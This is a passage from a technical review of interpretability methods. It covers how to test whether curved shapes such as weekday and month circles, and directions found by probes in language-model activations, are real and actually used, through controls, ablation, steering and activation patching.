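and that component accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first component changes steadily from one end of the century to the other, in half a wave. The second completes a whole wave, so it is high at both ends and low in the middle. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, which looks like a smooth arch. The two components account for 61% and 15% of the variance, so the plot seems to be a good summary.

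The waves appear because PCA depends only on the distances between points. In a random walk, the squared distance between two years depends on the number of steps between them. The table of these distances therefore has the same pattern of shifted rows as the word co-occurrences that produce circles of months. Its eigenvectors are also waves, exactly if the sequence forms a loop and approximately if it has two ends. The slow waves come first because neighbouring points are close together. Other sequences produce much the same arch if similarity falls smoothly as points get further apart in the sequence.

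The order of the years along the arch is correct, but its smoothness and symmetry are misleading. For example, 1900 and 1999 are both high on the second component but have nothing in common. The error is visible in the distances in the full space. Each step of the walk is nearly at right angles to all the others, so 1999 is only about ten times as far from 1900 as 1901 is, compared with 99 times as far on a straight line.

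A bend can also come from the choice of distance. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes. Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table, produced two horseshoes, one for each party. They had replaced each distance $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which is close to $d$ for similar members but levels off for dissimilar ones. They show that this turns evenly spaced points on a line into a horseshoe, whereas untransformed distances would recover the line. Repeating an analysis with untransformed distances shows whether the bend depends on the measure, though in this case PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

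Small shifts create waves too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all carry the same signal $z(t)$, but with a small time shift $\tau_i$ for each neuron because the recordings come from different sessions. Neuron $i$ then responds with

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

so a signal that needs one dimension gains a second component shaped like its own slope. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, warn that PCA optimises a statistical property of the data, which may not match the most intuitive reading of the result.

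An arch can also hide a second variable. If the points fill a long, thin strip, the second component may depend again on position along the strip instead of position across it. *Manifold learning* (2023), a review of methods for finding curved shapes, describes this failure in methods based on eigenvectors and treats a horseshoe as a possible sign of it. Researchers should therefore check whether later components track a variable that the first two miss.

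### Scatter behind the averages

A plot of the seven centroids doesn't show how widely the activations are spread around them. Gupta and colleagues collected passages of web text that end in the name of a day of the week and recorded the activation at that name in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the plane of the ring, neighbouring centroids were about 0.90 ring radii apart. The root-mean-square distance of activations from their own centroid was 0.65 radii, so the activations for different days overlapped.

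This scatter could mean that some contexts move a day around the ring towards its neighbour, or that context moves all seven days together. To find out, Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each passage, one for each weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven separate clusters, which showed that context had mostly moved all the days together without turning the ring.

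Averaging can also put a centroid where there are no activations. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that give two days equal weight, for example by saying that something happens sometimes on one day and sometimes on the other. When the days were two or three apart, the activations at the final full stop formed two clusters, one in the direction of each day. For days two apart, the clusters were about 0.43 radii from the centre. Suppose the days are Monday and Wednesday and the clusters are equally large. On an evenly spaced ring, their average lies 0.27 radii from the centre in the direction of Tuesday, which the prompts don't mention. A researcher who looked only at the average, without plotting individual activations, could conclude that the model represents this uncertainty as a weak Tuesday.

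The curve between centroids is interpolated, so it needs its own evidence. One idea is that points along it represent the time of day, with late Monday lying towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "It was 6am on Monday". They found shifts in the expected direction, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in a footnote, where they describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

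### Order supplied by the labels

A closed spline fits seven centroids perfectly in any order, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the centroids lie in calendar order. Wurgaft and colleagues state that they used the known order of the values to set the coordinates along their curves.

Methods that learn a projection from labelled activations can produce a false shape even more easily. With 100 inputs for each day of the week and 4,096 dimensions, a projection learned without a penalty on its weights could place all 700 activations exactly at their labelled days' positions on a circle, even if the labels were random. Scoring the projection on held-out inputs exposes this overfitting.

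Shuffling the labels is another way to check that the shape is real. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) permuted the category labels while keeping the speech networks' activations unchanged. Manifold capacity, which measures how easily a linear readout can separate the categories, fell close to its lower bound.

Neither held-out inputs nor shuffled labels can test whether the model represents the days in order. If the days form seven clusters at right angles to one another, a projection that arranges the clusters in calendar order will also place held-out inputs correctly. Shuffling the label of each input breaks up the clusters as well as the order, so the real labels will fit better whether or not the model represents the order. To test the order, we have to keep each day's inputs together and shuffle the day names between groups.

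Seven days can be written in $7! = 5{,}040$ sequences. A loop can start at any of the seven days and run in either direction, so 14 sequences describe the same loop, which leaves

$$\frac{7!}{7\times 2} = 360$$

distinct cyclic orders. This is why the shortest tour through the centroids has only a 1 in 360 chance of following the calendar by accident, if all orders are equally likely. The test needs enough values to be informative. Four seasons have only three cyclic orders, so the correct one would come out shortest a third of the time by chance, whereas twelve months have almost 20 million.

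The chance of passing by luck is higher if a researcher tries many layers and reports one that passes. With 32 independent layers, at least one would pass by luck about 8.5% of the time. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem because the calendar order was the shortest for every ring they fitted, including one at each layer from 2 to 28, with distances measured in the full space. So the weekday order in these models is not an accident, but the test gives little information about how closely the days resemble a circle.

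### What a flat plot leaves out

Suppose each weekday's centroid is a vector of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to the other four days. The centroids are almost equidistant. But the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, so the first two principal components show seven evenly spaced points on a perfect circle, in calendar order. The plot accounts for 36% of the centroids' variance. Monday is 2.25 times as far from Thursday as from Tuesday on the plot, but only 1.03 times as far in the full space. The calendar order also gives the shortest loop through the centroids, so this arrangement passes the order test.

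A better test is to leave out one day and predict its centroid from its neighbours. For Tuesday, the simplest prediction is the midpoint of Monday and Wednesday. We can compare its error with the error of a prediction that ignores order, the average $\bar c$ of the other six centroids:

$$E = \frac{\lVert c_{\text{Tue}} - \tfrac12(c_{\text{Mon}} + c_{\text{Wed}})\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{Tue}} - \bar c\,\rVert}$$

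If $E$ is below 1, the neighbours carry information about the missing day's position. The table gives the result for five noiseless arrangements. The first four differ only in size on a plot of the first two components.

| Arrangement of the seven days | Variance in the plot | Monday–Thursday distance relative to Monday–Tuesday | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circle | 100% | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| Ring with second and third harmonics of radius 0.3 and 0.1 | 91% | 1.96 | 0.46 |
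| Random walk that returns to its start | 66% | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Neighbours with a similarity of 0.05 | 36% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| All days at right angles | 33% | 1.00 | 1.13 |

Even on a plain circle, $E$ is not zero, because the midpoint of two days lies inside the circle. Noise pushes $E$ towards 1.13, the value for days at right angles to each other, so a high value may only mean that each centroid averages too few sentences. Researchers should repeat the test for each of the seven days, since an average can hide one badly placed day.

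A plot of the first two components may also hide a ring. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that combine a clock time with a day, the first component followed the time and explained 19.5% of the variance. The ring lay in the plane of the second and third components, which together explained 25%, so a plot of the first two would have shown it edge-on. Even a plot of the right plane can flatten a curve that bends out of it, as Modell and colleagues found for weekdays and months.

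### Shapes that come from word statistics

A shape can pass all these tests and still have a simple origin in the training text. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from word co-occurrences, with the same mathematics that explains the waves of a random walk. But for the months, the similarities are between the model's learned vectors, so the circle is a property of the embedding and not just of the plot.

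Karkada and colleagues tested where the circle comes from by deleting every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the analysis left out May). Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, should occur more often near "December" than near "August". In their model, word $i$ is most common at a time of year $t_i$:

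$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $K$ depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. Every pair of seasonal words therefore carries information about the calendar, and deleting the pairs of months removes very little of it. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

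This could mean that the circle is a by-product of the data. Word embedding models have the circle even though they do no calendar arithmetic, so finding it in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others in which a model represents cyclic concepts as circles without using the circles for the computation.

But even if word statistics explain why a model has a circle, later layers may still use it. Calling the circle a by-product implies that they don't, and only an intervention can test that. The deletion experiment also counts against the idea that the circle only records which month names appear together. It fits better with the embedding having picked up the time of year, which affects many words.

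Unlike fixed word vectors, language models can use context to change how they represent a word. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the ring formed by the months' representations becomes more circular from layer to layer. Running the same shape analysis on word embeddings is therefore a useful comparison. If a language model's ring is no different, its layers may only have passed on what the word vectors already contained.

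### The minimum set of checks

A claim about shape needs at least five checks. Three follow from the errors above: shuffling the labels, testing on held-out values, and measuring distances in the full space. The other two are repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model and repeating it on new prompts.

Comparing against the untrained copy matters most when the names of the values share tokens. In the models Gupta and colleagues studied, each weekday is a single token. An untrained network gives each token a random vector, so it would put the seven days at roughly equal distances from each other. But if the tokenizer splits years into digits, 1987 and 1988 share three of their four tokens. An untrained network may then give them similar activations, and years could appear to group by decade because of their spelling alone.

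New prompts should change the task and the token position as well as the wording, because the shape can depend on both. Tiblias and colleagues found that the best-fitting shape for the same dates changed with the question. Gupta and colleagues found that, in web text, the weekday ring shrank to roughly a tenth of its radius at positions after the day's name. Their evidence therefore supports a ring at the name itself, and a claim about the model should specify that position.

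| Check | Error it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, first for single inputs and then for whole values | A fit that works equally well for random labels or any order | Almost equidistant values with a slight trace of order |
| Untrained copy of the model | A shape that comes from spelling or from the network's design | A shape learned from word statistics that later layers don't use |
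| Held-out values | A curve drawn through unrelated clusters | A random walk, because its neighbours are close together |
| New prompts | A shape tied to one template, task or token position | A shape that comes from another variable that varies with the concept in all the prompts |
| Distances in the full space | Arches and circles that the projection creates | A ring of averages with wide scatter around each one |

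## Testing whether the model uses a direction

Only intervening on a direction can show whether later layers rely on it, and the results can mislead. The intervention may have no effect even though the model uses the concept, or it may change the output even though the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary inputs.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a direction from an activation. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1, such as a probe's weights after rescaling, and let $\mu$ be the average activation. The ablated activation is

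$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d$$

Ablating a direction $d$ makes the activation's component along $d$ the same for every input, so later layers can't get any information from that direction. Elazar and others introduced this kind of test for probed concepts in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. They removed the directions that a linear probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a concept's probe score did not reliably show how important the concept was for the task.

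Steering moves the activation along the direction instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance along $d$ between the average activations for the current value and the target value, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Moving activations in a straight line suits a concept with two values better than one whose values lie on a curve.

Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save an activation from this run and insert it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the patched component matters for recalling where landmarks are. But a whole activation carries many concepts. To swap only one, researchers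 can restrict the patch to a subspace:

$$h_b' = h_b + VV^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

The activation $h_b$ comes from the base run, which researchers alter, and $h_s$ comes from the source run. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

Many papers use "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, but in work on causal abstraction the term also implies a comparison with a hypothesised algorithm. For example, a good model completes the base text "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". The algorithm might first determine whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, then answer with the other name. In a source text that opens with "John and Mary", the repeated name comes first. If we give the algorithm the value "first" while it processes the base text, it answers with the second name, "John". An interchange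 intervention makes the corresponding swap in the network, and the hypothesis predicts that the network will also answer "John".

### Learning which subspace to swap

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there are usually too many pairs to test, so researchers sample them. A score of 100% means the algorithm predicts the network's answer under every swap they tried.

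The score depends on the subspace, and the right subspace rarely coincides with a few individual neurons. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and others in 2023, learns the subspace. Researchers choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions. They then run many pairs through the network with the swap in place and use gradient descent to adjust $V$ so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict the concept, this search selects directions that change the output.

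In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the search to the two-name task in GPT-2 small. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token, reached about 70% accuracy. One direction in the output of that layer's attention module reached about 48%, but when they searched each attention head separately, every head scored 0%. The information about name position was spread across the heads, so a study that patched them one at a time would have missed it.

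The search fits parameters, so it can overfit, as a probe can. If researchers train $V$ on a single pair of facts, it may only learn to make the network return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues therefore require many training pairs and test pairs that don't overlap with them. The search also assumes a flat subspace. Nonlinear alignment maps drop this assumption but need further restrictions to keep the result meaningful.

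### A perfect probe on a number the model ignores

A small example shows how a probe can be perfect while the model ignores what it reads. Let a concept $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and let the activation consist of two numbers:

$$h = (c,\; c + \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model looks only at $h_2$ and answers yes when it is positive, which is correct 97.7% of the time. The best linear probe has weights $(1,0)$. It reads $c$ from $h_1$ without error, and any weight on $h_2$ would only add noise.

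| Ablated direction | Activation afterwards | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the probe's weights | $(0,\; c+\varepsilon)$ | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| $(0,1)$, what the model reads | $(c,\; 0)$ | 50% | 100% |
| $(1,1)$, the line between the centroids | $(-\varepsilon/2,\; \varepsilon/2)$ | 50% | 50% |

Ablating the probe's direction changes nothing, even though the model depends entirely on $c$. The experiment shows only that the model doesn't use $h_1$. A probe's weights describe the cleanest way to read the concept. That direction may differ from the one in which activations move when the concept changes, and from the one that later layers read.

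Only the ablation in the third row removes the concept completely, because it makes the two centroids coincide. Researchers should fit a new probe after an ablation to check whether it was complete. Harding's test also requires that probes for other concepts still work.

Even the probe's direction can be ambiguous. With a ridge penalty of $\lambda$, the weight on $h_2$ is $\lambda/(0.25+\lambda)$ times the weight on $h_1$. This ratio is 4% for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 80% for $\lambda = 1$, so the direction that gets ablated depends partly on the penalty. Tiwari and colleagues found this problem with logistic probes for truth. All of the probes had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but stronger penalties changed which dictionary directions mattered most to the probes. The overlap between a penalized probe's top 30 directions and the unpenalized probe's top 30 (shared directions as a fraction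 of all those on either list) fell from 0.62 with a weak penalty to 0.07 with a strong one.

### A truth direction and its parts

For their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a truth direction that can be computed without choosing a regularization penalty. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Ablating the whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model depends on it to some extent.

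They then tested which of the 16,384 directions in a sparse autoencoder carry this effect. One ranking listed the autoencoder's directions $d_i$ by their alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$. The other listed them by how strongly a small change in their coefficient would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 200 of each list had only 22 directions in common, though chance would give between two and three. To ablate a set $S$ of directions, they subtracted its contribution to the activation:

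$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the coefficient of direction $i$. Ablating 54 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. The same number of directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones flipped 1%. The model answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign of garbled output.

The gap was narrower when they chose the directions on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. There, 28 shared directions flipped 12.2% of the answers and 28 probe-only directions flipped 8.5%. A comparison with 16 directions of each kind helps to explain why alignment alone is a poor guide:

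| Directions ablated (16 of each) | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and typical coefficient together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

A direction can align well with the probe but have a coefficient near zero on these statements, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Once the selection took the coefficients into account, the probe did lead to directions that affect the output.

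It is less clear that these directions represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of the imbalance arises because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the flip rates still differ, at 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. If the model used these directions to work out which answer would be a lie, we would expect ablating them to cause both kinds of error. The results fit equally well with the directions just making the model more likely to answer "True".

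### Used but hard to read, readable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches both ways between decodability and causal effect in a vision transformer trained to count squares and rectangles. The network divides an image into patches, keeps a token for each patch, and computes its answer from an additional summary token. Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, removed one to make a second image, and copied the activations of single tokens from one run to the other.

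| Token and layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weak | Changes the count to the source's |
| Object, final layers | Above 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary, middle layers | About 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary, final layers | Above 90% accuracy | Changes the count to the source's |

Timing may explain both cases in which patching had no effect. In the final layers, patching the objects probably comes too late, as with the release dates in Llama 2-7b. In the middle layers, patching the summary token comes too early, because attention can still overwrite it. Huang and Chang offer a similar explanation but call it preliminary.

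The weak probe scores on the middle-layer object tokens call for some caution, because more data might have produced a better probe. Training used 750 of the 1,000 images, and the activations have 768 dimensions. The patch also replaced the whole token, which may hold partial information that later layers combine into a count. In images with more objects, patching one object raised the count from 1 to 2 but never restored the correct total of 3.

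A probe can also recover a concept on inputs where the model answers incorrectly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a word to one key, continue with filler text, assign another word to a second key and then ask for the first word. They selected the trials in which the model answered with a wrong word from a set of about 50 words. With 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct word in 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing. In the other three settings, which had more filler or a harder question, the probe recovered it in between 12.4% and 39.0% of such trials.

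Karim and colleagues describe the correct word as present but not used. The probe shows that the word is present, but the final layer is a poor place to test whether the model uses it. The model scores every possible next word by taking little more than a weighted sum of the final layer's activation, so information about the correct word may have raised that word's score while another word still scored higher. Other experiments in the study suggest such competition between candidate words. When the researchers patched in activations from successful runs, late attention modules tended to restore the correct answer and late multilayer perceptrons tended to undo it.

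### Why a gradient is not an intervention

Testing many directions by ablation takes many runs of the model, whereas a single gradient gives the sensitivity of the output to all of them at once. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use gradients to follow concepts through training. They fit a linear probe to a concept, take the $k$-dimensional subspace $U$ that its weights span, and compute the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. The share of the squared gradient that lies in the subspace is

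$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g\rVert^2}$$

with both sums over a sample of token positions. In a $D$-dimensional activation, a random subspace of the same size would have an average share of $k/D$. The measure, Concept Energy, compares the two and then subtracts the result for a control task with random labels, of the kind that Hewitt and Liang devised:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/D} - \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/D}$$

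With equal subspace sizes, a Concept Energy of 1 means that the concept's subspace has twice the control's share of the squared gradient.

Wang and colleagues computed Concept Energy for 12 linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of two Pythia language models. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This order depends on which point in the Concept Energy curve we use. The point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy has accumulated comes before the steepest rise in selectivity for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, often after the probe's score had levelled off.

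They warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an ablation can make a large one, and the two often disagree. Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the activation along some direction, and $z = 5$. The loss and the size of its slope are both about 0.007. Extrapolating from that slope, moving $z$ to 0 would add about 0.03 to the loss, but it actually adds 0.69. When the model is confident in the correct word, the gradient is close to zero even if the answer depends heavily on the direction.

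The opposite error occurs when a direction has a large gradient but is inactive on the inputs being tested. A small push along it would change the output, but ablating it would remove nothing. This may partly explain why the 16 most sensitive directions in the truth-probe study flipped only 5.4% of answers. Gradients are useful for choosing candidates, which researchers then have to test by intervening.

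### Backup copies

An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the direction, because another part of the model may do the same job. In the two-number example, suppose the model answers yes when $h_1 + h_2$ is positive. Ablating either number alone leaves the model's accuracy at 97.7% or higher, while ablating both reduces it to 50%. Some components may also become active only after another one fails. McGrath and others found such backup behaviour in language models, in work cited by Makelov and colleagues.

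To rule out backups, researchers can ablate several candidate directions together, or ablate the concept at every layer from some point on. Steering also helps, since in the modified example a strong enough push on $h_1$ changes the answer even though ablating $h_1$ does not. A study should report both, because successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, while successful ablation shows that the model needs it.

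### Damage and matched controls

An intervention can also change the output by pushing the activation off-manifold, where it no longer resembles anything the model produces on ordinary inputs. A study of which language a model writes in shows how to separate this damage from a specific effect. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran principal component analysis on activations for 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages and chose the component that best separated the languages. The tests used different sentences. For each steering change, a control pushed the activation equally far in a random direction $r$ of length 1:

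$$h'_{\text{rand}} = h + \lVert h' - h\rVert\, r$$

At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts along the language direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random directions left it at 86.6%. The size of the change alone therefore doesn't explain the switch in language.

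The control was less clean in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where random directions also caused some drift between languages in the late layers, so an effect there is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds this drift. Srivastav also measured how often the output repeated itself. In the last layer of Qwen, even weak steering made almost all the characters Chinese, but interventions at this layer often ended in repetitive loops. Choosing a layer only by the share of Chinese characters would therefore have favoured the layer where steering was most fragile.

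Ablating the language direction in Qwen's last layer reduced the Chinese share from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model mostly switched to English. Ablating it in early or middle layers had no effect, and the model could still write in the target language after some of the ablations, particularly in Spanish. Srivastav concludes that the model encodes language in a partly redundant form. The random controls match the length of the steering change, so we can't use them to measure how much of the last-layer ablation's effect is damage. An ablation needs its own control that removes an equal amount from the activation in another direction.

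Random directions are also a weak control, because in a space of 2,048 dimensions a random direction has on average only 1/2,048 of its squared length along any given direction that the model uses. A stricter control would be to steer equally far along a direction that the model uses for something else, such as one of the other principal components. If that also switched the language, it would cast doubt on the claim about the language direction.

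### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can produce exactly the predicted answer without damage and still identify the wrong subspace. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. It computes three hidden numbers and then a weighted sum of them:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The number $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The number $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning that it stays at 0 for every input. If we patch from a source with $x = 5$ into a base with $x = 1$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden numbers become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. This happens because the patch uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to change $h_2$, which the network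 never uses on ordinary inputs.

Distributed alignment search can find directions like this because it selects for any direction that changes the output as predicted. Many such directions can exist in a multilayer perceptron. In GPT-2 small, each perceptron has 3,072 hidden numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues used the search to find a direction for name position in the layer 8 perceptron, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the two-name task. They then removed the part of the learned direction that the output weights map to zero and patched along the rest.

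| Patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% would leave no preference between the names on average. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the perceptron direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Patching the whole perceptron activation, which includes the learned direction, didn't weaken the preference.

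Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. They also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and point out that a 50% reduction in the model's preference for the correct name can be trivial. If the model favours that name by 50.5% to 49.5%, a shift to 50.25% halves the preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three with an effect of this size would change it. This disagreement is a good reason to report both the share of answers flipped and the change in preference.

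Wu and colleagues also try to show that the check rejects the correct direction in the copying network. They remove the disconnected part of $(0,0,1)$, which leaves $(0,\, 0.4,\, 0.2)$, and find that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the hidden numbers become $(1,\, 1.6,\, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line. The check can't distinguish the two directions because the network has a single output, and only one line in the hidden space affects it.

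Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, since rotating the hidden space would exchange the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, though, a similar rotation would have to mix the perceptron's hidden numbers with the residual stream. They also consider whether the perceptron really has two subspaces for name position whose effects normally cancel, which would explain why patching the whole activation does so little. They find this implausible because their results suggest that the same coincidence would have to occur in every perceptron between two components that pass a concept along the residual stream.

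## Testing whether the model uses a curved shape

An intervention can show that later layers read a subspace without showing that they use the curve inside it. Suppose we replace one point with another in the plane that contains a weekday circle, and the model's answer changes from Tuesday to Friday. The answer would change in the same way if the model represented the days as seven unrelated points. To show that the model uses the curve, we also need evidence that position along it controls the output, so that a small move along the curve changes the answer to a neighbouring value. We also need evidence that some step in the model's computation depends on the curvature and would fail on a straight line.

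### Is a circle one representation or two?

Points in a plane may represent two unrelated concepts, one along each axis, rather than form a single representation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a representation $f$ reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is also reducible if one part is zero on some inputs and not on others, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A circle cannot be split in either way. However we rotate the axes, each coordinate carries information about the other. At the top of the circle, for example, the horizontal coordinate must be zero.

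Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v^\top f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v^\top f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

$S$ is the information that the two parts still share after the rotation that best separates them. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band, whose width is set by $\epsilon = 0.1$. A single two-dimensional representation should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

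They grouped the directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by the product of $S$ and $1 - M_\epsilon$. The clusters for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. With a different combination of the two measures, the months cluster ranked 105th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the cluster was active.

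The result depends on which dimensions are tested. If seven equally common days lie on a plain circle without noise, no such band holds more than two of them, so $M_\epsilon$ is 2/7, or 0.29. If the ring also has second and third harmonics, the days span six dimensions, and some direction gives six of them the same coordinate. $M_\epsilon$ is then at least 6/7, or 0.86, for the same ring. Engels and colleagues computed both measures only on planes. A good score therefore means that the days don't split into two parts in the plane, but they could still be nearly equidistant in the full space. Engels and colleagues also note that their definitions are purely statistical and involve no interventions.

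### Moving a day around its circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles for both concepts but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do calendar arithmetic.

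In the two larger models, the researchers intervened at the token that names the starting day or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the day's angle. They then wrote a different day's position into the probe's plane and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. The averaging stops the model from recovering the original day from a copy elsewhere in the activation.

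In early layers, the change had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) was on average 2.58 above the original answer's, or odds of about 13 to 1. A circle in the plane from the sparse autoencoder did nearly as well, with a gap of 2.01, although the search for that plane had not used the calendar questions. The circle also transferred better between layers, still producing a gap of 2.32 at layer 6, where the ordinary probe from layer 8 had no effect. The interventions stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

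These swaps only replaced one real day with another. A further experiment at layer 5 of Mistral tested points across the rest of the plane, at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to twice that of the circle. The model's answer depended on the angle, and even points well outside the circle, where ordinary activations don't lie, led to the day at that angle. This is good evidence that the model reads a two-dimensional quantity, because seven days in cyclic order don't fit along one direction.

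But it doesn't show that the circle itself matters. If later layers compute seven weighted sums of the two coordinates and choose the largest, they divide the plane into seven wedges, so the answer depends only on the angle. Such a model would work just as well if Monday lay twice as far from the centre as Tuesday. Engels and colleagues leave open whether models use any representation in a way that requires it to be nonlinear.

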